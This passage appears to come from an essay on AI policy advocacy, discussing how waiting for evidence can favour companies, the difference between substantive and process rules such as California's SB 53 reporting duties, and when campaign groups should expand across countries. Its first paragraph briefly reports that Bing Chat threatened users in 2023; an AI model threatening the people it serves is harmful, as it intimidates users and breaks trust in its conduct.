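One danger of this caution is that waiting for evidence can favour the companies that are withholding it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* points out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their products. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes.

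The paper distinguishes substantive rules, which restrict what companies may do, from process rules, which make them disclose or document something. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. It argues that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner. SB 53's reporting duties are process rules, and they may produce evidence that California would never have obtained by waiting.

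That is a good argument against asking governments to wait for proof of harm before requiring any disclosure, but a weaker one for expanding every campaign at once. Process rules can also do harm by creating false confidence, and a government that learns how capable a company's models are may decide it wants a similar model of its own.

How much campaigners lose by waiting for results depends on how much time is left. In the five-country example with a perfectly reliable verdict, a group with ten years should start in one country unless it is more than about 86% confident that its approach helps. With three years, the threshold falls to about 62%. With two years, the verdict comes too late to use, so the group should start in all five if it thinks the approach is more likely to help than to harm.

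Industry won't wait for the results, and lgonza's count of ministerial meetings in Britain shows how one-sided the debate could become if safety groups held back. A group can instead keep briefing politicians while it tests whether its message encourages racing, and postpone larger commitments, such as a campaign for a national AI agency, until it knows more.
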